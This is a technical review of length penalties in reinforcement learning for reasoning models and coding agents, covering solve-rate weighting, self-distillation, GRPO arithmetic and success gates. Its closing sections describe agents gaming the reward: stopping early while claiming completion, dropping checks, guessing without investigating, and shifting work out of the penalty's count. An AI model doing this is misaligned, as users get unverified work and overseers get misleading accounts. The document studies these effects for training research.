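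Pardinas and colleagues also sorted the 30 AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. On the six hardest, the solve-rate model had 22% accuracy, compared with 10% for the fixed-penalty model, and wrote longer answers. On the 19 easiest, its correct answers were 6% shorter and its accuracy was 94%, compared with 96%. Some of this pattern would appear between any two models, because selecting problems that one model often failed makes that model look worse than it is. *CODA* (2026) criticizes an earlier solve-rate penalty for suppressing length without moving effort to harder problems. In Apriel-Reasoner, the solve-rate model did use more tokens on hard problems than the fixed-penalty model, though that may only mean that training shortened those answers less.

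### Turning the penalty off for a while

Solve rate doesn't measure how many steps a task requires. An agent may succeed every time at converting 200 files to a new format, but the job still takes hundreds of steps. A penalty weighted only by solve rate is strongest on such a task.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin on a small agent model, combines the solve rate with a budget for each problem. The budget b is the median length of correct answers that earlier versions of the model gave to that problem. An answer within the budget has no penalty, and a longer one has a penalty of

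α · s · (length − b) / (maximum length − b).

Suppose the budget is 8,000 tokens and the maximum is 40,000. An answer of 24,000 tokens is halfway between them, so its penalty is α/2 if the model always solves the problem and α/16 if it succeeds one time in eight. With α below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

Training alternates between phases with this penalty and phases without any. The model can try longer approaches in the phases without a penalty, then trims what it doesn't need when the penalty returns. Moonshot AI had already used a similar alternation for Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor started from. *Beyond the Verdict* also uses penalty phases to train its code judge. In those phases, the penalty applies only to high-scoring runs, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward.

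The Nanbeige developers published no comparison of training with and without the alternation or the solve-rate weight. They report that reinforcement learning as a whole raised accuracy and reduced tokens on six tests, but much of the shortening came before the stage that used the length penalty. On LiveCodeBench, a previous stage that rewarded general response quality had already cut the average answer from 25,905 to 15,182 tokens and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.1%, close to the finished model's 72.5%. The developers applied the length penalty while training on reasoning problems. For the agent training that followed, they describe rewards for outcomes and individual actions but no length penalty.

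### How solved tasks get longer

Average length is a poor measure of overwork on easy tasks, because the set of tasks that a model can solve grows during training. If harder tasks join the easy set once the model learns to solve them, the set's average length rises even when no single task takes longer. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, avoid this by keeping the set fixed.

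1. They take the model at one point in training, sample 32 answers to each test problem and keep the problems it solves every time.
2. They measure the average answer length on those same problems at every other saved point in training.
3. As a reference, they take the shortest average among the points where accuracy on the set was still 100%.
4. The "length-scaling tax" is the percentage by which a model's average exceeds that reference.

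For one of these easy sets, the reference length was 854 tokens. At the end of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averaged 1,016 tokens, 19% more, and its accuracy on the set was slightly lower, at 98.6%. The 19% somewhat overstates the increase, because the reference is the lowest of many noisy averages. But answers on the easy sets kept getting longer no matter when in training Wan and colleagues selected the sets, while accuracy stayed roughly level. The longer answers contained more hesitation words and more repeated phrases.

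Ordinary training doesn't correct this growth, because every advantage is zero when all runs in a group succeed. The model's behavior on such a task can still change, since the same parameters produce its answers to every task. If training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write "check again", it also becomes more likely to write it on easy ones, where the zero advantages provide no training signal to counter the change.

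Wan and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the starting model solved in at most four of eight attempts. After 400 steps, the tax on one fixed set was 54.7%, compared with 43.4% when training used the full mix of problems, and accuracy rose by the same amount. The developers of FrogNano and Composer 2 also gave easy tasks less weight in training, for other reasons.

### Learning from the model's own recent past

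A length penalty restores a training signal for groups in which every answer is correct, but it always favors shorter answers, even when the current length is right. Wan and colleagues instead train the model to stay close to how it recently behaved on tasks it solves. They call this length self-distillation.

If any of the eight answers in a group fails, the model trains on the group with ordinary reinforcement learning. If all eight succeed, the model learns from a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the model's own recent parameters. Each past version's weight in that average halves every four updates. As in Kimi K3's distillation, training moves the model's token probabilities toward the teacher's, including the probabilities of the tokens that end an answer. So if the teacher is more likely than the model to stop after a correct result, the model learns to stop there more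 often.

A teacher only a few updates old can't restore behavior from a thousand steps earlier, but it slows further drift. In a test where the influence halved every eight updates, the tax fell from 9.1% to 2.9%, while overall accuracy fell from 41.9% to 40.5%.

On three mathematics competitions, the main version of the method raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 44.2%. Answers to easy problems shortened from 997 to 859 tokens, while answers to the rest lengthened from 2,329 to 2,511. The method's accuracy depends on which tasks go to the teacher and how recent the teacher is. Accuracy was 22.1% when Wan and colleagues picked the groups for distillation at random, and 30.4% when the original, untrained model was the teacher.

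### The test on a search agent

Wan and colleagues also trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching documents. They tested it on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, allowing up to 48 turns and 20,000 generated tokens per run. They compared three versions of their method, which differ in how they measure the distance between model and teacher, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a length penalty that is stronger on easier questions.

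| Training | Solved | Turns | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 29.50% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
| RL with length penalty | 22.58% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
| Self-distillation, main version | 30.72% | 5.24 | 2,706 | 4,252 |
| Self-distillation, reverse version | 29.60% | 4.93 | 2,147 | 4,035 |
| Self-distillation, sampled-token version | 31.65% | 5.66 | 2,715 | 4,140 |

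The penalty and the main version of self-distillation shortened runs on easy questions by the same amount. On the other questions, the penalty cut tokens by 16%, while self-distillation added 5%. So weighting the penalty by difficulty did not stop it from shortening runs on hard questions, and the agent's solve rate was almost 7 points lower.

The penalty's design, which follows *AdapThink* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), may be one reason. In the first version of that method (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the length term has full weight when nearly all answers to a problem succeed or nearly all fail, and less weight in between. If the search agent's penalty kept this feature, it also applied strong pressure on the hardest questions.

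The 7-point drop is too large to be explained by chance in which answers the agent sampled, but the 1.2-point gain from self-distillation could be. Neither figure accounts for differences between training runs, since Wan and colleagues report no repeats. They also tested only one penalty strength, which they don't report, so a milder penalty might have saved most of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In AdapThink's own tests on mathematics and code, answers became 17% to 21% shorter and scores rose by about 6 points. The BrowseComp-Plus result is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that difficulty weighting makes a penalty safe, but it can't show whether penalties work better than distillation. Comparing them would require testing several penalty strengths and plotting success against length for each.

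### What the solve rate misses

The solve rate has the advantage of measuring difficulty for the current model, so the length penalty adjusts automatically during training. It rises on a task as the agent improves at it. If the higher penalty then makes the agent less thorough and it starts to fail, the penalty falls again.

But agents also fail for reasons that more work can't fix, such as a broken test or a missing file. The adaptive length penalty is weakest on these tasks. Efficiency depends on how much another step raises the chance of success, and when the solve rate is zero, that gain could be large or nonexistent.

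The solve rate also can't rank tasks at the extremes. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a model attempted each of 3,000 problems eight times. It solved 56.8% of them every time and never solved 17.4%. The problems it always solved all have a solve rate of 1, however much work each needs. A budget for each problem, based on the lengths of its correct answers, can distinguish between them. In training, though, the best such budget cut reasoning by only 4.5%, while a uniform penalty cut it by 5.9%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the budget, 80.3% with the uniform penalty and 81.3% with neither.

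A solve rate estimated from a group of eight runs is noisy. If an agent solves a task half the time, 29% of its groups will have a measured rate of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. A successful run also raises its own group's rate. On a task with a true rate of 0.125, the groups that contain a given successful run average 0.23, so that run's penalty is nearly twice what was intended.

These errors matter more when a method depends on a cutoff than when the penalty is proportional to the solve rate, because in the proportional case they partly average out over many groups. By the arithmetic in *DRIFT* (2026), if a task's true solve rate is 80%, nearly 17% of groups will have only correct answers. Self-distillation would then treat the task as solved and stop rewarding success on it for that update. When Wan and colleagues relaxed their cutoff from eight correct answers to seven and then six,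 accuracy fell from 41.9% to 40.9% and then 39.3%.

### Judging difficulty without a solve rate

An agent has no solve rate for a user's request. It makes one attempt, usually with no program to check the result, so it has to judge difficulty from the task itself. Training can teach this only indirectly, by reinforcing short runs on tasks with some features and allowing long runs on tasks with others.

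Evidence from new mathematics problems suggests that this works. On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues' model wrote about 500 tokens for the easiest problems and nearly 3,000 for the hardest. When they raised the share of AIME problems in a mixed test from zero to 60%, the average response grew from about 500 to 2,200 tokens with the same instructions. However, competition problems resemble one another, and the model had trained on many of them. A one-line bug report about an unfamiliar company's code offers fewer clues about difficulty. Bai and colleagues also found that models underestimate how many tokens their own runs will use.

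Unlike a model that writes a single answer, an agent can revise its judgment of a task's difficulty as it works. The first failed test may show that a bug that looked trivial involves six files. Composer 2's penalty curve leaves room for the extra work, but the penalty is just as light for an agent that is lost. During training, a developer could multiply the curve by the agent's solve rate on each task, so that long runs would be penalized lightly only on tasks where the agent often fails.

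## How does the penalty change what the model learns, and should failed runs pay it?

A length penalty changes what an agent learns only if it lowers the reward of some runs on a task more than others. If the penalty also applies to failed runs, the shortest run gets the highest reward when every run on a task fails, so training on hard tasks can teach the agent to give up quickly. Exempting failed runs prevents this but gives the agent no reason to stop when it is stuck. The exemption seems safer for tasks the agent might still learn to solve, but in Apple's budget experiments, a formula that penalizes failed runs did almost as well as one that doesn't.

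### What cancels within a group

Subtracting 0.3 from every reward in a group also lowers the group's average by 0.3, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore doesn't discourage a migration just because every run takes hundreds of steps and loses a lot of reward. Only the differences between runs matter, and they depend on the shape of the penalty. The table shows how much more the longer of two runs loses under three penalties, before any weight is applied.

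| Lengths of the two runs | Linear, x | Composer 2's curve, k = 1, q = 0.5 | Logarithmic, ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

With a linear penalty, the gap depends on the difference between the lengths. With a logarithmic penalty, it depends on their ratio. For example, ln 20 − ln 10 and ln 200 − ln 100 both equal ln 2. With these constants, Composer 2's curve falls between the two.

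The penalty's shape also determines whether the steps a task requires affect how strongly wasted steps are penalized. Suppose one run wastes 5 steps and another wastes 15. With a linear penalty, the difference between their penalties is the same whether the task needs 5 steps or 95, because the necessary steps cancel. With a logarithmic penalty, the difference is ln(20/10) = 0.69 on the short task and ln(110/100) = 0.10 on the long one, so it penalizes the ten extra wasted steps about seven times less on the long task.

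### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO, the group-based algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, divides by the standard deviation, which can give a tiny penalty a large effect. Three invented groups of four runs show how much that effect depends on the group.

| Group | Penalties | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Four successes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
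| Two successes, then two failures | 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 | +1.03, +0.97, −0.99, −1.01 |

When every run in a group succeeds, making every penalty ten times larger changes nothing, because the standard deviation also becomes ten times larger. For the same reason, lowering the penalty's weight doesn't make training gentler on such tasks. In the mixed group, successes with penalties of 0.01 and 0.04 end up only 0.06 apart, compared with 2.68 in the first group.

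Without the division by the standard deviation, which Cursor omits, the first group's advantages range from +0.015 to −0.015, and the penalty's weight still controls how strongly length affects training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* follows Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of the algorithm designed to remove biases from rescaling advantages. The division causes bias even without a length penalty. In a group of eight with seven successes, the standard deviation is 0.33, while in an evenly split group it is 0.5, so the division scales up the easier task's advantages about 1.5 times as much.

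Dr. GRPO and Composer 2 also drop GRPO's second division, which divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens. With that division, the longer a failed run is, the less each of its tokens is discouraged. In an example from AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, which documents a system for training web agents, failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. The division made the training signal on each token about 2.4 times weaker in failed runs than in successful ones, and the agent drifted toward longer runs. In a recipe that keeps this division, a length penalty may therefore partly correct a side effect of the algorithm.

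There is little evidence on how these choices affect final accuracy. The main run in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of another coding agent, used neither a length penalty nor division by the standard deviation. Its accuracy was 60.1% to 62.0% at five points between updates 220 and 380, then fell to the mid-to-high 50s by update 500. An earlier version with both features scored 61.4% at update 500. But the two versions also differed in how they handled data from slightly outdated copies of the model, so the comparison doesn't show that either feature prevented a decline.

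### Why charging failures can teach an agent to quit

Suppose three runs on a hard task all fail, at lengths 3, 8 and 99. With Composer 2's curve at k = 1 and q = 0.5 and a weight of 0.04, their penalties are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.72. The average reward is −0.32, so the advantages are +0.24, +0.16 and −0.40. Training reinforces the run that stopped after 3 units and discourages the 99-unit run, even if the longer run had found the right file.

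A success in the group doesn't entirely remove the problem. The next table adds a fourth run that solves the task after 99 units and compares a penalty on all runs to one with a success gate.

| Run | Advantage, all runs penalized | Advantage, success gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails after 3 units | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Fails after 8 units | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Fails after 99 units | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| Succeeds after 99 units | +0.45 | +0.21 |

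When the penalty applies to all four runs, the run that quits after 3 units still gets a positive advantage. When it applies only to successful runs, training discourages all three failures equally and reinforces only the success.

A concave penalty makes this worse for early exploration because it grows fastest over the first steps, when an agent typically reads the code and finds out what the task requires. Under the concave curve, the penalties for failures at lengths 3 and 8 differ by 0.08. Under a linear penalty that also reached 0.72 at length 99, they would differ by 0.036. If Cursor penalizes failed runs, its curve gives an agent that is going to fail a stronger reason not to start than a linear penalty would.

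The danger also grows over time, because an agent that quits more often succeeds less often, which leaves more groups with no success to outweigh the quick failures. Dividing by the standard deviation would make this worse, because the three failures' advantages would become +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40, as strong a signal as the agent gets from solving a task.

The gate has a drawback, which shows in the table's last row. The success's advantage is +0.21, but it would be +0.75 with no length penalty. The three exempt failures pull the group's average penalty down to 0.18, so the success's penalty of 0.72 is 0.54 above average, and its advantage falls by that amount. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dilution of the length baseline and lists it among the reasons that simple length penalties can severely reduce accuracy. A developer can avoid it by comparing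 a successful run's length only with those of other successes. The success in this example is the only one in its group, so it would keep its full +0.75.

### The case for charging failures

Failed runs cost money too, often more than successful ones. When a success gate limits the penalty to successful runs, a failure after 400 steps gets the same reward as one after 10, so an agent that has no chance of success can keep repeating itself without lowering its reward.

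The gate still leaves some length penalty on tasks that the agent solves occasionally. If a run uses x units whether or not it succeeds, and succeeds with probability p, the average penalty is C(x) without the gate and p · C(x) with it. On a task the agent solves one time in ten, the gate cuts the average penalty to a tenth. This works much like the solve-rate weights in the previous section, but without estimating difficulty. When p is zero, so is the penalty, which suits a task the agent is about to learn but lets it waste units on one that nobody can solve.

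Some training recipes go further and exclude any run that reached the maximum length from training, a practice called overlong masking. The model then receives no length penalty for such a run and isn't discouraged from failing either. Cursor's report cites mixed results from other teams, including one that found masking made outputs lengthen too quickly, which is some evidence that leaving these failures unpenalized encourages rambling. Cursor saw no benefit from masking at small scale and left it out, and FrogNano's developers also turned it off.

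Someone who wants the agent to solve the most tasks within a given total length should penalize failed runs too, because the proof in favor of a constant penalty per unit of length counts the length of failures. But that proof assumes that training finds the best behavior, and the same rule can be wrong while the agent is still improving. A long failed attempt may be practice on a task the agent will soon be able to solve. If the agent learns to quit such tasks, it no longer produces the rare successes it could learn from.

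Published systems differ on the question.

| Method | Length penalty on a failed run |
|---|---|
| Discounting (Ayoub and colleagues) | None |
| Powered length penalty (Ling and colleagues) | None |
| FrogNano | None |
| Adaptive length penalty (Xiang and colleagues) | Same as for a success in its group |
| Apriel-Reasoner | Full, while successes get a reduced one |
| SWE-2 | Same as for a success, as the formula is written |
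| Composer 2 | Not stated |

Apriel-Reasoner's rule is the reverse of a success gate, and the model still improved on hard problems. However, it writes single answers, and its penalty starts only at 14,000 tokens, so wrong answers of 2,000 and 10,000 tokens get the same reward. Apple's comparison of Linear-Cost and Gate is a closer test because it trains an agent. Linear-Cost penalizes failed runs from the first step, while Gate gives every failure zero. The two did about equally well, although they also treat successful runs differently. The fail-fast problem evidently doesn't always appear, at least when the agent already solves a fair share of its training tasks.

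For Composer 2 the matter remains open. Cursor describes the penalty as something it adds to the reward and mentions no exemption.

### When training discards the easy groups

Developers often discard groups in which every run has the same outcome. If they do this before subtracting the length penalty, as FrogNano's developers did, the agent never learns brevity from groups in which every run succeeds.

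If an agent solves a task 95% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight runs contain only successes, and at 99% the share is 92%. The penalty therefore has less effect as the agent masters a task, and none once the agent succeeds every time. In the groups that remain, at least one run failed, and the advantages mostly reflect the difference between success and failure. Wan and colleagues found that answers to already-solved problems kept growing during ordinary training, so leaving those problems alone doesn't keep runs on them short.

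The filter partly protects an agent whose failed runs lose reward, because it discards groups that contain only failures, such as the three runs of lengths 3, 8 and 99. But it keeps mixed groups, including the one above in which quitting after 3 units got an advantage of +0.09.

Filtering may help explain the complaints that SWE-1.7 overthought simple tasks despite its length penalty. Pan and colleagues describe a data pipeline that filters out tasks with little learning signal. If those included the tasks that the model always solved, the penalty rarely acted on the kind of request that users complained about. Cursor's reason for not dividing by the standard deviation concerns groups of equally correct runs, so it seems to have kept them. Keeping them would suit its aim of being quick on easy requests.

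### A baseline weighted by length

The baseline can also be a length-weighted average instead of the group's plain average. Cognition has used one since SWE-1.6 and reports that it significantly stabilizes training. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives the same baseline as the one that makes the training signal least noisy.

For each run, the training procedure computes a gradient s, the change in the model's parameters that would most increase the probability of that run. It multiplies s by the run's reward minus a baseline b and averages over runs. Subtracting b doesn't change the update on average, because the average of s over all possible runs is zero. It does change how much the update varies from one sample of runs to the next. That variation is smallest when the average of |s|² · (R − b)² is smallest, where R is the reward. Setting the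 derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = average of (|s|² · R) / average of |s|².

This is an average of rewards in which runs with larger gradients get more weight. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) credits the formula to Weaver and Tao (2001) and notes that it equals the plain average when reward and gradient size are uncorrelated. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weights for training agents and reasoning models over long runs.

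Computing |s|² separately for every run is impractical, so Hao and colleagues make an assumption. If the gradients of different tokens are about the same size and point in unrelated directions, |s|² is proportional to the run's length. The baseline then becomes

b = sum of (length · reward) / sum of lengths.

AsyncWebRL reports averages of 5.1 steps for successes and 12.5 for failures. In a group with one success and one failure of those lengths, the plain baseline is 0.5 and the length-weighted one is 5.1/17.6 = 0.29.

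| | Plain average | Length-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the success | +0.50 | +0.71 |
| Advantage of the failure | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| Success: advantage · length | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| Failure: advantage · length | −6.3 | −3.6 |

With the plain average, training discourages the failed run more than it encourages the successful one, because the failed run has more tokens. The length-weighted average always balances the two, which is probably part of why the method makes training more stable when failures are much longer than successes.

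The length-weighted baseline doesn't penalize length, because it is the same for every run in the group. Two failures of different lengths get the same advantage, and an equal penalty on all runs still cancels out. GRPO, in contrast, divides by length, so it discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one.

The derivation has two weak points. First, if the gradients of tokens in the same run point in similar directions, |s|² grows faster than length, up to length squared. In the example, weighting by length squared would give a baseline of 0.14 instead of 0.29. Second, the proof assumes that b doesn't depend on the run being scored, but in practice the average includes that run's own reward. If a run contains half of its group's tokens, its reward gets half the weight in its own baseline, which shrinks the update from the longest runs.

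Hao and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of eight answers and no length penalty. Accuracy on a single attempt was 95.3% on MATH-500, compared with 95.1% for GRPO, 68.5% compared with 68.0% on AIME 2024, and 50.0% compared with 50.2% on AIME 2025. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded differed more on AIME 2025, at 85.3% compared with 81.3% for GRPO. The model also stayed closer to its starting point and kept more variety in its outputs. Only their GRPO version divided by the standard deviation, so the baseline may not explain all of these small gains.

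Cognition added a length penalty when training the same model, SWE-1.6. In *Introducing SWE 1.6*, Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in which the penalty kept the number of turns flat during training while the solve rate stayed similar. The finished model also made more parallel tool calls than its preview version, which they attribute partly to the penalty. They don't give the penalty's shape or say whether it applied to failed runs.

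The baseline didn't solve every stability problem. Cognition writes in its account of SWE-2.1 that, before that model, swings in run length often made training unstable.

### Penalizing single turns

Composer 2 applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including its summaries of its earlier work. A penalty on individual turns can be more selective.

In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to fix bugs in code repositories. (Muon is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes.) Their length penalty acts on each turn separately and reaches 0.5 when the model's response exceeds 2,048 tokens. A tool error in the turn adds another 0.5. They limit the combined deduction to 0.25 and subtract it from the advantage of every token in that turn. They exempt the last turn from the length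 penalty and cap the penalty's total over the run.

This penalty discourages long responses but not long runs. An agent that takes 60 turns of 300 tokens writes 18,000 tokens with little or no penalty, while a single response of 3,000 tokens triggers the full deduction. The penalty also applies to failed runs, but it gives the agent little reason to fail quickly, because quitting doesn't improve the advantages of turns it has already taken.

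Ruan and colleagues also don't use groups. The agent makes one run per task, and the baseline comes from the outcomes of earlier runs on that task, so training never waits for a slow run to complete its group. They rescale advantages across all the model's tokens in the batch, so a deduction shared by every token would cancel, but one shared only by the runs on a particular task would not. This puts tasks that need long responses at a disadvantage to other tasks. A group baseline would prevent that.

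The full recipe reached higher training success than the baseline methods for both models. Its success kept improving, while success declined in several runs that used the common optimizer Adam. The recipe changed the normalization, baseline and limits on updates along with the penalties, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty. Ruan and colleagues also trained versions without the length penalty, without the tool-error penalty, and without either. They plot training success for these versions but draw no separate conclusion about the length penalty. Success curves alone don't show whether penalizing long turns made the runs shorter.

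## When does the penalty make an agent cut corners?

An agent learns to cut corners when skipping a piece of work reduces the length penalty by more than the work would have earned in reward. It is most likely to skip checks, because most of them find nothing. In *Beyond the Verdict*, an agent that judges computer programs improved as its typical run shortened from about 26,000 tokens to 17,000. The penalty seems to have removed waste at first, but the agent got worse as runs shortened further to 13,000, apparently because it was then skipping useful work.

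### Four failures and their signs

Cutting corners can mean four different things, and each would look different in the training data.

| Failure | What the agent does | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Ends the run with work left to do | More failed runs that end well below the limit, often with a claim that the task is complete |
| Dropping checks | Does the task but tests it less | Fewer test runs per task, a steady training score, and more faults in tests that the reward doesn't include |
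| Guessing | Answers without investigating | Almost no tool calls or reasoning, and similar lengths on easy and hard tasks |
| Gaming the count | Moves work to where the penalty doesn't count it | Penalized length falls, but cost, running time or some uncounted quantity doesn't |

The penalized length falls in all four cases. It also falls when an agent drops real waste, so a developer needs the other signs to tell these apart.

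### The code judge that ran fewer experiments

*Beyond the Verdict* describes Arbiter, an agent with 35 billion parameters that judges solutions to programming-contest problems. Arbiter reads a problem and one candidate program, runs experiments in a sandbox and gives a verdict. If it rejects the program, it normally also writes code to generate an input that should make the program fail. The study's main measure, "hack success", is the share of truly incorrect programs that Arbiter breaks with a valid input.

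The reward depends mostly on this evidence. Correctly rejecting a program earns 0.05, and an input that actually breaks the program earns another 0.75. Working code, a legal input and the right type of failure earn smaller amounts, which bring the total to 1.

Without a length penalty, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training updates. The share of aborted runs rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly all because they hit the 30-minute time limit. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so the growth came from longer turns. The extra length did little good. Over 100 updates of a training run without the penalty, hack success rose only from 59.8% to 60.9%, while the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 74.8% to 57.8%.

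The developers then tried a penalty that was active at every update. Median length fell from 25,900 to 12,900 tokens. Reward and hack success both peaked during the decline, when median length was 17,200 tokens.

| | At 17,200 tokens | At 12,900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| Hack success | 62.3% | 59.1% |
| Median turns | 10 | 7 |

By the end, only 1.1% of runs were aborted, so avoiding timeouts could do little to shorten runs further. The fall in turns suggests that the agent cut experiments instead. A loss of 3.2 points in one training run is modest evidence, but the timing fits this explanation.

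The penalty has three gates. A run loses 0.6 only if all of these are true:

- It earned at least 0.9.
- At least a quarter of its group shares the highest reward.
- It is longer than the upper quartile of those top-scoring runs, meaning longer than about three quarters of them.

Arbiter trains on groups of 16 runs. Suppose eight runs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn less than 0.9. The penalty lowers the rewards of the two longest successful runs to 0.4 and leaves every other reward unchanged. If only three runs had earned 1, the penalty would not lower any rewards, so rare successes on hard problems keep their full reward. The penalty never applies to failed runs, so it doesn't favor failing quickly.

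However, the threshold is relative, so when all the successful runs get shorter, it falls too, and the longest quarter is still penalized. This probably explains why length kept falling as long as the penalty was on.

The developers therefore alternated phases with and without the penalty, turning it on for 20 updates at a time when the reward stopped improving, starting at updates 90, 160 and 230. Compared with an unpenalized run from the same checkpoint, the alternating run had shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and avoided a late decline in reward. The finished Arbiter wrote 22% to 33% fewer tokens per program than its base model with the same tools, but took one or two more turns. Its hack success was 62.7%, versus 40.6% for the base model.

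A developer would want this pattern of less writing and no fewer experiments. But all of Arbiter's training contributed to it, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of alternating. Turning the constant penalty off permanently at 17,200 tokens might have worked as well.

### The shopping model that stopped reasoning

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. The model reads the shopper's recent activity, then writes some short reasoning and one search query. It uses no tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. But its developers trained it with six different rewards from the same starting point, which makes the effect of the penalty unusually easy to see.

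They object to a plain length penalty because length alone doesn't show whether reasoning is good. Short reasoning may mean that the shopper's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular product. Long reasoning may repeat itself or connect purchases in different categories. Suppose a careful answer has a quality of 0.80 and takes 60 tokens of reasoning, while a guess has a quality of 0.60 and takes none. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, the careful answer's reward is 0.50, which is lower than the guess's reward of 0.60.

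With the plain penalty, quality at first reached 72.8% with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, nearly matching the 73.2% that training on quality alone reached with a median of 62. The share of outputs with any visible reasoning then fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality ended below its starting level.

| Reward | Quality | Hard failures | Median reasoning tokens | Outputs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
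| Starting model | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 | 92.0% |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 | 97.0% |
| Plain length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Quality gate, fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 | 97.4% |
| Separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 | 97.0% |
| Self-adjusting penalty weight | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 | 97.6% |
| Multiplied reward, rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 | 98.5% |

Hard failures include empty queries and products that the shopper's history doesn't support. Under the plain penalty, the score for grounding in the shopper's behavior was 0.388, compared with 0.762 from training on quality alone. The queries still read well, with an expression score of 0.806 compared with 0.764. A developer who judged only how natural the queries sounded would have missed the drop in grounding.

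The remedy in the last row has several parts. The penalty applies only to answers that pass a quality threshold, and only if the group contains at least two such answers with different lengths. The shorter of these good answers set a budget for that input. Staying below the budget earns nothing extra, and exceeding it multiplies the reward:

reward = quality · e^(−λ · excess),

where excess is the number of tokens above the budget divided by the budget, and λ sets the strength.

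Suppose the budget is 20 tokens and λ is 0.4. An answer with a quality of 0.80 and 30 tokens of reasoning has an excess of 0.5, so its reward is 0.655. An answer within the budget would beat it with a quality of 0.70. Multiplying quality by the length penalty therefore isn't enough to keep better answers ahead, so the developers added a rank check. When two answers clearly differ in quality, the check weakens the penalty until the better one ranks higher. If that fails, the group's rewards ignore length.

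The developers credit the quality gate with the recovery, but they introduced the gate and the budget together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The quality score also relies partly on the same model judge that supplied the training reward, which may inflate the later versions' scores.

A model can learn to guess without any length penalty. *Beyond the Verdict* reports a test that rewarded Arbiter only for the right verdict, with training programs that were 85% incorrect. Tool calls fell from 4.9 per run to fewer than one. The training reward rose, but accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The underlying problem was that Arbiter could earn the reward by guessing, and a length penalty makes guessing even more attractive.

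### Why checks go first

A final check lengthens every run but changes the outcome of only a few. Suppose it adds 0.03 to the length penalty, and in 2% of runs it catches a fault that the agent then fixes. Over 100 runs, the check adds 3 to the total penalty and turns two failures into successes worth 1 each. Runs with the check therefore score 0.01 less on average, and training removes it. Without the penalty, the check would raise the average score by 0.02, and training would favor it.

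Incomplete tests further reduce the reward an agent gets for running the check. If the tests behind the reward cover only half of the faults the check catches, the check earns 0.01 per run instead of 0.02. Catching the other faults helps the user but doesn't increase the reward.

Agents also fail to fix many of the errors they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured ten models on command-line tasks. After producing a complete solution, the models started a check 99.5% of the time, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time. At that rate, the check in the example would raise the expected reward by about 0.005, and even a small length penalty would train the agent to skip it.

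Some checks add work without improving results. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, had an agent repeatedly review its own patches for 500 reported bugs, and 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no change in the code. This procedure solved 36.8% of the bugs in about 189,000 steps, while a procedure with a single attempt per bug solved 37.8% in about 41,000. A penalty that removed those reviews would have saved many steps, apparently without reducing the number of bugs solved.

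A success gate doesn't protect useful checks, because it still applies the penalty to successful runs, and most runs with a check would have succeeded without the check.

A length penalty that grows more slowly as a run gets longer changes which checks an agent skips. As the earlier comparison of a quick fix and a long migration showed, the same check can add too much penalty to be worth doing in a short run but still be worth doing in a long one. The effect on Composer 2's own testing is unknown.

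### Agents that test less without a length penalty

An agent can start testing its work less during training even without a length penalty. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter coding agent whose reward was 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The agent went through the training tasks twice. It ran tests 2.87 times per run in the first ten updates of the first pass and 1.58 times in the first ten of the second, a fall of 45%. Two variants showed falls of 44% and 57%, with the larger fall in the variant that had a testing tool and reminders to use it.

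Training limited each run to 60 turns, and the average run took 52. The limit may have left the agent too few turns for testing, but each result comes from a single training run, and the cause isn't established.

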